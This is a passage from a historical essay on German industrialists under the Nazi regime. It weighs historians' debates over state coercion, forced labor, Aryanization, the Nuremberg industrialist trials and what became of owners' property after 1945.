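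| Dividend at 6 percent | RM 6 million | RM 6 million |
| Kept by the company | RM 7 million | RM 3 million |

Many firms kept large reserves in this way, and Buchheim and Scherner treat these as a source of independence. Hayes objects that the reserves were large partly because companies weren't allowed to do much else with the money. They couldn't build without permits and materials, and the state fixed the interest that reserves could earn. Degussa, for example, had the money for its central factory but not the materials.

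Officials could influence how a company used its capital without giving its chairman an order, as long as some of his managers wanted the state's contracts. In 1938–39 Degussa and IG Farben were spending so much on new plants for rearmament and the Four Year Plan that they risked using up their reserves. The heads of both companies announced spending cuts, but several of their division managers had become attached to expanding with state support, and spending continued. Until 1945, Degussa's wholly owned subsidiary Auergesellschaft ignored the parent company's attempts to limit its debts, because the military authorities that bought its products backed it.

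Most of the extra wartime profit at American companies also went to taxes or stayed inside the companies. Germany began limiting what shareholders received earlier, in peacetime. Shareholders there kept their ownership and a modest dividend, while managers and officials argued over how to use the rest of the profit.

### Forced labor

German industry's expansion after 1941 depended on forced labor. In August 1944 about 7.6 million foreigners were working in Germany, roughly a quarter of the workforce. About 1.9 million of them were prisoners of war, and most of the rest were civilians. Over the whole war around 13.5 million foreigners worked there, counting concentration-camp prisoners, and historians estimate that some 12 million of them did so against their will. Many worked on farms, but in armaments factories foreigners could make up a third or more of the staff.

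Workers' conditions depended on the regime's racial rules. French civilian workers usually received wages and could sometimes leave the factory grounds. Polish and Soviet workers had to wear badges, received less food and pay, and faced much harsher punishment. Concentration-camp prisoners received no wages, and the SS, which ran the camps, could kill those who became too weak to work.

A company that had lost its German workers to the army could ask the local labor office for replacements. From March 1942 Fritz Sauckel, a Nazi regional leader, organized the supply, and his officials rounded up people in the occupied territories, especially in Poland and the Soviet Union. Camp prisoners came through a different procedure:

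1. The company applied to the SS, or from late 1944 to Speer's ministry.
2. Officials checked whether the work was important enough and whether the company could house and guard the prisoners.
3. The company often paid for barracks and fences, while the SS usually supplied the guards.
4. In many cases, company engineers went to the camp and picked the prisoners they wanted.
5. The company paid the SS a few Reichsmarks for each prisoner's working day, and the money went to the state.

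Firms had to apply for prisoners, which is important evidence about who took the initiative. The SS didn't usually send prisoners to companies that hadn't asked for them, and studies of individual firms have found many requests and few cases of outright compulsion. Managers did face pressure to meet production targets, and by 1943 there were hardly any free workers left to hire. Even when a firm applied because it feared losing its contracts, it made the request itself.

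IG Farben's synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz shows how state pressure and company initiative could combine. Hayes argues that the company built there, and at the speed the state demanded, only because its leaders feared for their monopoly. But its managers then sought prisoners from the camp to build the plant. In 1942 the company paid for a separate camp beside the site, at Monowitz, because the daily march from the main camp wore the prisoners out. About 35,000 people passed through Monowitz, and most died there or were sent to be killed at Birkenau, the nearby extermination camp.

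In *Profits and Persecution*, Hayes (2025) examines the part that leaders of about a hundred of the most significant German firms played in the persecution of European Jews. His discussion of forced labor deals mainly with Jews and other camp prisoners. According to the Jewish Book Council's review of the book, he concludes that big business put its full energies into carrying out Hitler's aims and never raised any material objection to them. Hayes reaches this severe judgment even though he is among the historians who give most weight to state pressure on companies.

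Forced labor also helped companies prepare for defeat. Bauerkämper writes that, as the war turned against Germany, firms exaggerated their need for workers and material to avoid cutbacks and keep resources for the postwar economy. Many of the workers they requested were prisoners who had little chance of surviving the war.

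## Could German industrialists influence or refuse the regime?

German industrialists could often turn down a particular project or bargain over its terms, but they had little influence over the regime's goals. Some helped pay for Hitler's election campaign in early 1933, and within months he was a dictator who no longer needed to win elections. Owners who obstructed a project that Hitler or Göring considered vital risked losing their property, and Jewish owners lost theirs whether or not they had obstructed anything.

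### Business money before Hitler took power

The historian Henry Turner found in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that most corporate political money went to conservative and liberal parties that competed with the Nazis. The Nazi Party got most of its money from membership dues, admission charges at rallies and gifts from ordinary followers. These findings count against the old claim that industrialists financed the Nazis' rise.

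A few rich men did give it substantial sums, above all Fritz Thyssen, the heir to a steel fortune. Others paid individual Nazi leaders, partly to have a friend in the party if it came to power. (Thyssen's supposed memoir, *I Paid Hitler*, is a weak source for the amounts, because a ghostwriter wrote much of it and published it without his final approval.)

Turner's findings don't clear industrialists of helping to destroy German democracy. Many wanted a government that could cut wages and welfare without parliament's approval. But most would have preferred a conservative such as Franz von Papen, chancellor for part of 1932, to Hitler.

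### The meeting of 20 February 1933

Three weeks after he became chancellor, Hitler spoke to about two dozen businessmen at Göring's official residence in Berlin. They included Gustav Krupp, who headed industry's main national association, Albert Vögler of United Steelworks and Georg von Schnitzler of IG Farben. Hitler told them that private enterprise couldn't survive in a democracy. Göring asked them for money for the 5 March election, which he said would be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred.

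Hjalmar Schacht, who was about to return as head of the central bank, then proposed a fund of RM 3 million for the Nazis and their conservative allies. About RM 2 million had arrived by mid-March. IG Farben gave RM 400,000, the largest sum from a single company.

The Nazis won 44 percent of the vote and, with their allies, a narrow majority. The businessmen's donations came when the party was short of money, but it also had the police and the state radio by then, so it's hard to say how many votes the donations added. Hitler was already in office when the businessmen gave the money, so these donations did not put him there.

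### What investors expected

Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the value of such connections in *Betting on Hitler* (2008). They listed businessmen who had given the Nazis money or political support, then looked for them among the executives and supervisory directors of nearly 800 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. About one company in seven had a connection, including many of the largest. Between January and March 1933, the connected companies' shares outperformed the others by 5 to 8 percent.

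Ferguson and Voth checked that the difference didn't come simply from the industries these companies were in. The difference is good evidence that investors expected connections to be profitable, but not that they were, because the new government had hardly any economic record by March 1933. The definition of a connection is also fairly loose. German directors often sat on many boards, so one man's support for Hitler could make several companies count as connected even if their other directors disliked Hitler.

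### What the donors got

Employers benefited from low wages, arms orders and the end of the unions whether or not they had given money. Donations became less voluntary. In June 1933 Krupp helped to set up the Adolf Hitler Fund, to which companies were supposed to contribute in proportion to their payrolls, and refusing was risky.

For a few years business had a powerful ally in Schacht, who became economics minister in 1934 while also heading the central bank. By 1936 he wanted slower rearmament and more exports, which would have suited many manufacturers. Hitler rejected this. In the memorandum that launched the Four Year Plan, he wrote that Germany's war economy must not depend on imports. He added that if industry would not support the new task, a few industrialists "will go under". He put Göring in charge of the plan. Schacht left the economics ministry in November 1937 and lost his post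 as head of the central bank in January 1939.

Companies still had influence under Göring if they were useful to him, but past donations made little difference. He made Carl Krauch, an IG Farben executive, his plenipotentiary for the chemical industry in 1938 because the Four Year Plan depended on synthetic fuel and rubber. Vögler had attended the February 1933 meeting, but Göring still overruled his steel company when it wanted to keep buying cheap foreign ore.

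Historians have become more skeptical that businessmen were enthusiastic about these policies. Understanding Society's *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021) quotes a foreword in which Hayes writes that "very few studies still posit enthusiasm for or even general acceptance" of them among leading industrialists and bankers. Many executives disliked the economic policy but still took the profits it brought them.

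### Junkers and the brown-coal companies

Hugo Junkers, who owned an aircraft factory at Dessau, was the first well-known industrialist to lose his business. The new Air Ministry wanted his patents and plant, and officials threatened to prosecute him for treason. He signed over his patents and then most of his shares in 1933, and the state bought the rest from his widow after he died in 1935. Hayes dates the forced sale to 1933, while Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, dates the takeover to 1934 and notes that the government compensated him. Junkers's companies had been close to bankruptcy in 1932, so he was in a poor position to hold out.

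In 1934 the government wanted more gasoline from brown coal, but the coal producers didn't want to pay for plants whose fuel would cost far more than imports. Schacht, although he was the businessmen's ally in the cabinet, issued a decree that forced them to put up the capital for a new company, Braunkohle Benzin AG (Brabag). Unlike Junkers, the producers kept their own companies, and they received shares in Brabag, but they could no longer decide where to invest part of their money.

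### The steel companies and the Reichswerke

The steelmakers of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, bought most of their iron ore abroad, especially from Sweden and Spain. German ore contained less iron and was more expensive to process. Stallbaumer's *Between Coercion and Cooperation* follows the conflict over German ore through the records of Friedrich Flick's coal and steel group. Wilhelm Keppler, an economic adviser to Hitler, hinted as early as February 1935 that the state might use force to get more German ore mined. In December 1936 Göring warned that an owner who couldn't decide to work his mines "must sell his property so that other people can do so".

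After months of talks, Keppler and Paul Pleiger, the official who later ran the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, concluded that the steelmakers wouldn't cooperate. On 23 July 1937 Göring announced that the state would mine and smelt the ore itself. Companies with ore fields around Salzgitter would have to hand them over in return for a minority of the shares in the new state company.

Ernst Poensgen and Albert Vögler of United Steelworks organized the opposition. They held meetings that August to write a memorandum against the plan and collect signatures. Göring followed their discussions through hidden microphones, telephone taps and an informer.

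Flick opposed the plan as well, but he thought the memorandum was too aggressive and offered Göring no alternative. One of his companies already mined low-grade ore, so he had something to bargain with. He went to the meetings while his associate Otto Steinbrinck negotiated with Pleiger. On 13 August Göring sent Flick a note thanking him for standing apart from the other steelmakers. American prosecutors used the note against Flick ten years later, but Stallbaumer doubts that he had chosen a side. A week after the note, he was back with the steelmakers, supporting a company they would own jointly in place of the Reichswerke.

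The opposition collapsed a few days later. Göring let the industrialists know that their resistance was starting to look like sabotage, and Hayes writes that Göring meant to use the economic sabotage laws against their leaders. Flick and several others refused to sign the final draft. Flick then spent several months settling which mines he would give up and how much he would invest in the Reichswerke.

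Nobody knows what Göring would have done if all the steelmakers had signed. Most of them were probably frightened, since they gave in so quickly, but they were also divided. Each company had to consider what the others might gain by settling first.

The companies kept their steelworks, but they lost ore fields and faced a new state competitor, the Reichswerke, which employed more than half a million people by 1941. The Reichswerke also made Göring's other threats more believable. Temin reports that when the steel company Gutehoffnungshütte refused to use German ore because it wasn't profitable, Göring threatened to absorb parts of the company into his own works.

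### Thyssen and the wartime dismissals

Fritz Thyssen of United Steelworks, an early backer of the Nazis, later turned against Hitler. When Germany attacked Poland in September 1939, he protested to Göring and left for Switzerland. The regime confiscated his fortune and stripped him of his citizenship. After France's defeat, the French authorities handed him over to Germany, which held him until 1945, part of the time in concentration camps.

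Thyssen's offense was political, since he hadn't refused any order for steel. Vögler and Poensgen stayed at United Steelworks, and production went on. The state could expropriate an owner like Thyssen with little disruption because salaried managers already ran the company.

The regime could also remove managers. Hayes lists several chief executives who lost their positions during the war, including Paul Reusch of Gutehoffnungshütte, Franz Josef Popp of BMW, and the aircraft makers Ernst Heinkel and Willy Messerschmitt. The reasons varied. Reusch had been on bad terms with the regime for years. Messerschmitt gave up the top job in 1942 after his company's new Me 210 proved dangerous to fly, but he kept designing planes there. The US Navy removed the managers of Brewster Aeronautical that same year, also for failing to deliver usable aircraft. Dismissals over bad aircraft therefore aren't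 good evidence of political terror, though Reusch's dismissal probably is.

### Refusals that went unpunished

Buchheim and Scherner collected cases in which companies said no to officials and suffered no penalty. Their examples and the cases above allow a rough comparison.

| Company | What it refused or opposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Junkers, 1933 | Giving up its patents and control | The state took over the company |
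| Brown-coal producers, 1934 | Paying for fuel plants | A decree made them pay |
| Ruhr steelmakers, 1937 | The state's plan for German ore | They lost ore fields |
| De Wendel's coal company, 1937 | Building a plant to make fuel from coal | No penalty |
| IG Farben, spring 1939 | Making more rayon for tires | No penalty |
| IG Farben, late 1930s | Putting a large sum into a third synthetic rubber plant, at Fürstenberg on the Oder | No penalty |
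| Froriep, late 1930s | Enlarging its machine factory without tax relief | Officials accepted its terms |

Urgency alone doesn't explain the pattern. The rubber plant at Fürstenberg was urgent, but IG Farben had a near-monopoly of the knowledge needed to make synthetic rubber, and officials had no one like Pleiger who could make it without the company. For iron ore they had Pleiger, and the mining methods were no secret. The steelmakers and the brown-coal producers had also resisted as a group, so the regime couldn't take its offer to another company.

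Several of the unpunished refusals were also partly about who should bear the cost. Froriep was willing to build if the state took some of the risk, and IG Farben was happy to make rubber. A company that haggled over money challenged Göring less than one that questioned whether Germany should use its own ore at all.

Refusing the regime could hurt a company's business even if nobody punished it. In the 1930s IG Farben didn't want to expand its output of synthetic fibers as fast as officials wished. The officials left the company alone but set up five regional fiber producers, partly with public money, to compete with it. With such episodes in mind, IG Farben's managers advised their chairman in October 1940 to join the government's plans for aluminum in occupied Norway. They thought the Reichswerke would probably move in if IG Farben didn't, and might go on to make magnesium as well.

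### How free was a company that could say no?

Temin thinks private ownership made little practical difference to how the Nazi economy worked, and concludes that the Nazis "were socialist in practice as well as in name". Officials signed long-term contracts with industry at fixed prices, but he calls these contracts "decidedly unequal" because an owner who didn't use his factory for the regime's purposes could lose it. He finds that German planning in the 1930s relied on the same basic tools as Soviet planning, fixed prices and official quotas. For example, a German mine that wanted to expand had to apply to the Four Year Plan for steel, and received a standard form stating how much it could have and of what type.

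Agriculture is his best example. The regime banned the sale of farmland, set farm prices and required farmers to deliver quotas to marketing boards. Farmers still legally owned their land, but they could no longer make most of the decisions an owner normally makes.

Temin also records differences that count against his conclusion. The Four Year Plan covered less of the economy than the Soviet plans did, and its officials did not try to check in advance whether their targets were compatible. German officials described price controls as temporary, while the Soviet Union fixed prices as a matter of principle. A bigger problem is that wartime America used some of the same tools. The War Production Board allocated steel by the ton, and another agency limited prices. If quotas and fixed prices were enough to make an economy socialist, the United States would have been close to socialist in 1943.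 The comparison with the Soviet Union therefore depends on the threat to owners, as in the Junkers case, and on how common and believable that threat was.

Buchheim and Scherner stress that the regime respected freedom of contract. They argue that the threat of nationalization was rare and mattered little after the first years of the Four Year Plan. The regime would have lost more than it gained by nationalizing a large part of industry, so managers had good reason not to take the threat seriously. Managers continued to judge investments by their expected long-term profit, and Buchheim and Scherner think that companies usually initiated new projects.

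Hayes attacked this account in a lecture in 2008. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements to force, and that many executives longed for a return to free markets and tried to protect their traditional business. His first objection is that threats were constant, and that Buchheim and Scherner leave them out:

- In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that the state would take full control of business if private companies didn't carry out the Four Year Plan.
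- In 1936 managers at the car maker Opel told General Motors, its American owner, that they faced "a veiled threat of confiscation". In 1939 the Americans withdrew from Opel's board and accepted the production of bomber parts, in order to prevent Junkers, by then a state company, from taking over.
- In October 1938 Göring demanded that industry earn another RM 1 billion from exports in the following year. Otherwise he would appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole branches of business. A memo of the meeting where steel and coal executives discussed this, apparently by Poensgen, states that business "never has been in such danger as today".
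- In January 1941 the vice president of the central bank told bankers that the right attitude to Nazi economic policy was their best protection against nationalization.

Göring's threat of a commissioner was also credible. In 1939 the government appointed Paul Walter as coal commissioner, with the power to dictate how much the mines produced and who received the coal. He was so incompetent that mine owners became eager to work with the regime, if only to get rid of him. Pleiger pushed him aside two years later.

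Buchheim and Scherner could point out that the regime took over few companies after 1938. Hayes thinks it had less need to because everybody had learned to comply. His examples are three companies that the state wanted private business to help finance. In 1934 the state had to issue a decree to make brown-coal producers contribute. In 1937 a threat of prosecution was enough to make steelmakers contribute. In 1941 the state set up Kontinentale Öl to exploit oil fields in eastern Europe and kept control of it. Private companies paid their shares without being forced, because they wanted part of the business.

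The private remarks are good evidence, since Poensgen and his colleagues weren't writing for the public. But an executive can mention a threat to win an argument. When Hermann Schlosser, the head of Degussa's managing board, warned his colleagues in July 1940 that a state-run system would come closer if business didn't take its opportunities, he was urging them to expand, and some of them may have wanted to expand into conquered territory anyway. By 1941, the companies that joined Kontinentale Öl could have been acting out of greed, fear or both, so this last case is the weakest of the three.

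Hayes adds that managers usually feared nationalization less than losing markets, patents and know-how to a competitor that cooperated, or to a new one that the state created. This helps to explain how managers could be free to refuse and still feel that they had to accept. Suppose a company expects a new plant to lose RM 5 million over ten years. It would normally turn the plant down. But if it believes that a state-backed rival will otherwise build the plant and take RM 20 million of its existing profits, it will build, even if no official has threatened anyone. Buchheim and Scherner would conclude that the company agreed for commercial reasons, and Hayes would add that the state had created those reasons. Bauerkämper writes more generally that the regime changed capitalism by "defining new parameters of rational economic decisions".

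Buchheim and Scherner published a reply alongside the lecture in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)*, and Hayes added a rejoinder. The two sides had already moved slightly closer. In an earlier article, Scherner had accepted that companies sometimes faced predicaments the state had created, though he and Buchheim wouldn't call this compulsion. Hayes allows that their account may be useful for fairly small companies.

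### Degussa's plants as a test

Hayes's second objection is that Buchheim and Scherner look only at what companies did with the state's projects, and not at what the state did with the companies' own projects. His main evidence is the three plants that Degussa wanted most in 1939 and never finished as planned.

The Degussa case fits Temin's view badly. The company wanted to use its capital for purposes that officials thought unimportant, but they did not seize the company or its money, or make it build something else.

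Degussa's experience also fits badly with the claim that companies had ample scope to plan their investment. A single official, Johannes Eckell, decided which of its plants could go ahead and when. Nobody had to threaten the company or make it an offer, so a study that counted only contracts and penalties would miss the episode.

A steel shortage is another possible explanation. The War Production Board restricted new American plants too, and nobody concludes from this that American owners had permanently lost their freedom. But scarcity doesn't fully explain Eckell's decisions. He first refused in early 1939, when Germany was still at peace and the shortage came largely from the government's own rearmament. He also gave materials to competitors for the same products. Degussa lost ground in hydrogen peroxide to plants set up by the state and to the companies of Albert Pietzsch, who had better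 political connections and was president of the official national chamber of business.

The products were also useful for war. Makers of synthetic fuel and rubber used sodium, and the armed forces were starting to find uses for hydrogen peroxide. So Eckell was choosing between producers as well as between military and civilian goods, and a private company's future depended on his opinion of it.

Hayes's account explains Degussa best, though he wrote the company's history and chose the example. Chemicals were also at the center of the Four Year Plan, and Degussa needed large new buildings. A company that only wanted to keep using its existing machines might never have had to deal with an official like Eckell.

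### Jewish owners and the Petschek mines

The argument about freedom of contract applies to owners whom the regime regarded as German. The regime wanted to remove Jewish owners, so cooperation could not protect their businesses. The forced transfers known as Aryanization began in 1933 with boycotts and pressure from local Nazis to sell. From late 1937 the national government took a larger part. It required Jews to register their assets from April 1938, and after the violence of November 1938 it issued decrees that excluded them from business and allowed officials to force a sale.

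Sellers were often paid, but they could not necessarily keep the money. Suppose a Jewish owner has to sell a factory worth RM 1 million for RM 600,000 in late 1938 and has no other assets. If he emigrates, he pays a quarter of his assets in flight tax. A special levy on Jews takes another fifth. If officials assess both on the sale price, he has RM 330,000 left in a blocked account. Changing this into foreign currency costs him at least 90 percent, so he arrives abroad with the equivalent of at most RM 33,000.

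Non-Jewish businessmen varied in how far they shared the ideology behind this. In *Profits and Persecution*, Hayes uses Fritz Roessler, chairman of Degussa's board, as an example of a common outlook. Roessler thought that Jews had too much influence on German culture and that the law should keep them out of certain professions, but he called the idea of Aryan supremacy "absolutely without scientific basis". Someone with these views might not have started the persecution, but he had little reason to resist it. Banks financed these sales more eagerly in 1937–38 partly because they feared that the state would otherwise create its own company to do it.

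The Petscheks were a Jewish family from Czechoslovakia. Its two branches, named after Julius and Ignaz Petschek, each owned large brown-coal mines in central Germany. Flick wanted more of this coal. In January 1938, after weeks of lobbying by Flick, Göring authorized him to negotiate for both branches' property. Göring had to approve any agreement, and he added by hand that he alone would decide how the property was distributed. A second letter on 1 February gave Flick the exclusive right to negotiate, which kept other German buyers out.

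#### The Julius Petschek group

The Julius Petschek group had some protection because it was selling its assets to an American-British holding company. George Murnane, the American who represented it, asked for $16 million in foreign currency. Göring rejected any payment in dollars, and the talks stalled. The April decree appeared to give Göring the power to expropriate Jewish property, and Flick, worried that Göring would take the mines for the state, asked him for a personal assurance that he wouldn't.

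Murnane could see that his position was getting worse as the persecution intensified, so in May he settled for about half the original price, still in foreign currency. The contract provided for $4.75 million in cash and a further $3.5 million on credit, though it isn't clear whether Flick ever paid the second sum. Göring let Flick pay in dollars after all because he wanted Jewish owners out of the economy.

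#### The Ignaz Petschek group

The Ignaz Petscheks refused to sell. In July 1938 the government formed a committee of officials from several ministries to deal with them. It investigated the group for tax offenses and eventually used these as the pretext for taking the mines. The officials hesitated for months because they worried that an openly illegal seizure, even from Jews, would make the public think the government was against private property, and that foreign and non-Jewish German shareholders would sue. But early in 1939 the Economics Ministry still put the mines under a trustee.

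Göring's authorization did not help Flick much here. Stallbaumer shows that Flick and Steinbrinck tried to use it to get a share of the property, and then had to negotiate with the Reichswerke, which they expected to receive the mines. Pleiger wanted hard coal in the Ruhr, so Flick offered some of his own mines there in exchange. The two sides argued for most of 1939 about which mines to include and what they were worth. As war approached, officials threatened to take Flick's hard-coal mines without paying him. In November Flick threatened to break off the talks and appealed to Göring, who replied that he was busy with other matters. Some officials at the Economics Ministry thought Flick's bargaining was harmful to a country at war.

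Flick and Pleiger signed a preliminary contract in December 1939. Flick got part of the Petscheks' brown coal and gave up a large share of his hard coal.

Stallbaumer thinks the steel crisis and the Petschek case followed from the same Nazi principle, that property ultimately belonged to the nation and an owner merely had the use of it under the state's supervision. The principle helps explain why Göring could dictate terms to Flick on both occasions, but not why Flick could negotiate and get something in exchange for his mines while the Petscheks lost theirs. The Petscheks had been producing coal that Germany needed, and the regime took their mines because the family was Jewish.

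## What became of German owners after 1945?

Owners with factories in western Germany mostly kept them or got them back within about ten years, while owners in the Soviet zone nearly always lost theirs for good. American courts convicted Friedrich Flick and Alfried Krupp of serious crimes, but by 1960 both men were again among the richest in Europe. The trials affected the ownership of German industry less than the border between the zones did, but they included detailed arguments about whether an industrialist could have refused the Nazi state.

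### Three trials at Nuremberg

American prosecutors put 41 industrialists on trial in 1947 and 1948. Lindner notes in *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial* that Krupp and Flick were tried as owners, alongside some of their top managers. IG Farben had no dominant owner, so the defendants in its trial were all company officials. Alfried Krupp was tried although he had become the sole owner of his family's firm only in December 1943; his father Gustav was too ill to stand trial.

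| Trial | Tried | Convicted | Grounds | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flick | 6 | 3 | Forced labor, plunder, support for the SS | 7 years (Flick) |
| IG Farben | 23 | 13 | Plunder (nine men), forced labor (five), with one man guilty of both | 8 years |
| Krupp | 12 | 11 | Forced labor (eleven), plunder (six) | 12 years (Krupp and two managers) |

Most of these results appear in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). (Its summary gives seven years as the longest Farben sentence, but two managers responsible for the Auschwitz factory got eight.)

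Prosecutors also charged the Farben and Krupp defendants with planning aggressive war, and the judges acquitted all of them on that charge. One of the Krupp judges still thought the firm's ties to the government and the military commands "amounted to a veritable alliance", according to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. He accepted that the defendants had not planned the war, though their firm had profited from it.

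The courts also declined to punish companies for what they had acquired before the war. In Flick's case, the judges held that they had no jurisdiction over his purchase of the Petschek mines. In the Krupp case, the majority took the same view of a metal factory near Vienna. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, officials forced an Austrian bank to sell Krupp its controlling stake in the factory for less than a third of what Krupp thought the stake was worth. Judge William Wilkins dissented and compared the firm to a bank robber with an army instead of a pistol.

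### Could they have refused?

The main defense in all three trials was necessity. The defendants argued that the government set production quotas, that a company could meet them only with the forced laborers the state supplied, and that a manager who refused would have suffered terrible consequences. The three courts applied different tests to this argument and reached different results.

The judges in the Flick trial asked whether a clear and present danger had threatened the defendants. They believed that no manager could effectively object to the workers he was sent, and that the secret police were ready to punish anyone who obstructed the forced-labor program. They therefore acquitted four of the six defendants of the forced-labor charge. They convicted Flick and his associate Bernhard Weiss because the two had sought a larger order for freight cars than the government required and then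 asked for Russian prisoners to build them.

In the Farben case, the judges accepted the defense that a man had been left with no moral choice, unless he had gone further than his orders or acted on his own initiative. They convicted five managers on this basis, mainly over Auschwitz, and acquitted the rest. In his dissent, which Mazal Library reproduces, Judge Paul Hebert wrote that Farben had largely fixed its own quotas and that its board "willingly cooperated" in using forced labor.

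The Krupp judges were the strictest about claims of coercion. They held that a threat excused a defendant only if it overpowered his will and made him do something he would otherwise not have done. Krupp's managers failed this test because, in the judges' view, the firm had shown an "ardent desire" for forced labor. The judges also compared the harm the defendants had feared with the harm they had done. At worst, refusing would probably have lost Krupp his plant and the others their jobs, and the judges held that this could not justify what happened to the prisoners.

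Some of the difference lies in the facts. The Krupp judges said the Flick case was different because most of Flick's colleagues hadn't wanted foreign workers. But the legal tests also mattered. For example, a manager who is short of 500 workers might hear that a camp can supply them, and apply. He would be afraid to refuse the state, but the question never comes up because he wants the workers. A court might acquit him if it looked mainly at the terror outside the factory, but would convict him if it looked at his own wishes.

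The acquittals are fairly weak evidence that industrialists had no choice, because a defendant had only to raise a reasonable doubt, not to prove that he had acted under compulsion. Later research also found that firms usually had to apply for camp prisoners, which fits badly with the Flick judges' picture of workers arriving whether or not a company wanted them. The prosecutors in that case made a good argument, quoted by Mazal Library, that the state would not have brought slave laborers to Germany if it had not known that industrialists would use them.

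The Krupp judgment is more useful on how much power owners had. Like Hayes, it treats the loss of a factory as a real possibility, but it holds that this is no excuse, since an owner under serious pressure could still have a choice.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission found it odd that the three courts treated necessity as a complete defense if the facts supported it. The industrialists' plea of necessity was mostly a claim that they had followed orders, which under Allied law could reduce a sentence but not prevent a conviction. The industrialists could therefore have a better defense than a soldier who pleaded his orders.

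### How Krupp got his property back

Krupp's sentence required him to forfeit everything he owned. The presiding judge, Hu Anderson, dissented from the forfeiture. Under Allied rules, confiscated property went mainly to the government of the German state where it stood, so most of Krupp's works could have gone to North Rhine-Westphalia.

Nobody carried out the order to confiscate Krupp's property. In January 1951 John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, reduced Krupp's prison term to time served and canceled the forfeiture. He argued that confiscation had no place in American legal practice and that no other Nuremberg defendant had suffered it. His point about consistency was fair, since Flick had also used forced labor and had kept his title to his companies. But the Allied law expressly allowed forfeiture, and French courts had often fined war criminals.

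Critics thought politics better explained McCloy's decision to release Krupp with his fortune. The Korean War had begun seven months earlier, and the US government wanted West Germany's industry and, before long, its soldiers. McCloy denied that this had influenced him. His motives are hard to establish, but he would have found the same decision much harder to make in 1946.

To meet an Allied condition, Krupp promised in 1953 to sell his coal and steel holdings within five years. He said he couldn't find suitable buyers, the Allied governments kept extending the deadline, and he never sold most of the holdings. Debt finally ended the family's ownership. The company had sold heavily on credit, and in 1967 its banks and the West German government required it to become a corporation in return for their help. Krupp died that July. His son had already given up the inheritance for an annual income,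 and a foundation took over the shares.

### Flick and IG Farben

Flick left prison in August 1950. Allied law required the big Ruhr owners to separate coal from steel, so he sold most of his coal interests in the early 1950s, partly to French buyers. He put the money into Daimler-Benz, where he eventually held almost 40 percent, and into paper and chemicals. German coal began a long decline in 1958, so the forced sale probably left him richer than keeping the mines would have.

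The Allies seized IG Farben in 1945, intending to break it up. In the early 1950s they divided its business in the western zones mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. This reduced the power of the old company's managers, but its shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the successors. A family with 1 percent of IG Farben got roughly 1 percent of each large western successor and lost its claim on plants elsewhere. Fritz ter Meer, a former IG Farben manager convicted of plunder and using slave labor, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

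### Expropriation in the Soviet zone

In October 1945 the Soviet military government ordered officials to take control of property that belonged to the German state, the Nazi Party and its leading members. Saxony held a referendum the following June on giving the businesses of "war criminals and Nazi criminals" to the state without compensation, and almost 78 percent voted yes. The other states in the Soviet zone did the same by decree. By 1948 the states had expropriated more than 9,000 businesses, of which nearly 4,000 were industrial. The Soviet Union ran about 200 of the largest plants itself, including Leuna, and had handed nearly all of them to East Germany by 1954.

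Officially, whether an owner lost his business depended on his conduct. Commissions sorted owners into lists and gave some smaller firms back. In practice, the owner of a sizable firm had usually made something for the armed forces or employed forced laborers, and officials could use either against him. Under the same standard, much of West German industry would have been expropriated. East Germany also later took over most of the firms it had spared, the last of them in 1972.

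The best test of how much wartime conduct mattered is to compare what happened to the same owner's property in the east and the west. IG Farben's shareholders kept a claim on Ludwigshafen and lost Leuna, though the same board had run both. Flick lost perhaps three-quarters of his industrial property, including the brown coal he had obtained from the Petscheks, because it lay in the east. He kept his western companies even though an American court had convicted him. Wartime conduct can't explain these differences, because each owner's record was the same in both places.

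But occupation doesn't explain everything:

- Hermann Röchling, a steelmaker in the Saar, had urged Berlin to conscript young people from Belgium and other occupied countries. A court in the French zone convicted him, and the French kept control of his steelworks until 1956, longer than the Americans or British held most comparable property. His record counted against him, but France also wanted the Saar's industry for itself. His family got the works back in the end.
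- Fritz Thyssen recovered much of the fortune that the Nazis had confiscated when he broke with them. A German denazification court fined him 15 percent of his assets for his earlier support of Hitler, so his conduct counted both for and against him.
- Carl Zeiss, the optical company, lost its works at Jena to the Soviet zone. American troops had held the town first, and when they withdrew they took more than 80 managers and scientists with them, who started again in the west. Expropriation could not reach people who had left.

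German reunification did not reverse the expropriations of 1945 to 1949. The two German governments agreed in 1990 to let them stand, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this in 1991. Former owners later received modest payments, unless they had substantially supported the Nazi system.

### What Jewish owners recovered

In the west, restitution laws dealt with the prewar transfers that the Nuremberg judges had left alone. The American military government issued the first in November 1947, and the French and British followed. The laws presumed that Jewish owners who sold property under the Nazis did so under duress. For sales after the racial laws of September 1935, a buyer who had paid a fair price still had to show that the sale would have happened without the Nazis, or that he had protected the seller's interests.

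The Jewish owner who sold his factory for RM 600,000 in 1938 and took only RM 33,000 abroad could claim the factory back after the war. In return, he had to repay the buyer only the part of the price that he had been free to use. Many claims ended in a settlement in which the buyer kept the property and paid the former owner an additional sum.

Restitution was the area in which wartime and prewar conduct made the most difference to western owners, since a businessman who had bought no Jewish property had nothing to return. But restitution had large gaps. Former owners living abroad had to find records and witnesses, many had died along with their heirs, and recovering buildings and machines did not always make it possible to rebuild a lost business. A separate law of 1957 covered bank accounts, jewelry and other things the German state had taken.

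East Germany returned very little property, but after 1990 Jewish families could claim what they had lost there between 1933 and 1945. A family whose factory had gone to a non-Jewish buyer in 1938 might recover it, but the buyer, whom the Soviet authorities had expropriated in 1946, could not.

### How far did large fortunes survive?

The western occupiers' currency reform of June 1948 also affected private wealth. Savers eventually got DM 6.50 for every RM 100 in the bank, so a family with RM 10,000 was left with DM 650, while a factory or a share in one kept its real value. A 1952 law then imposed a levy of half of everyone's net assets as of 1948, with allowances, mainly to help refugees. But people could pay over about thirty years. A family with a factory worth DM 1 million owed roughly DM 17,000 a year before interest, which a growing business could pay out of its profits. Small savers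 therefore lost a larger share of their wealth than most factory owners did.

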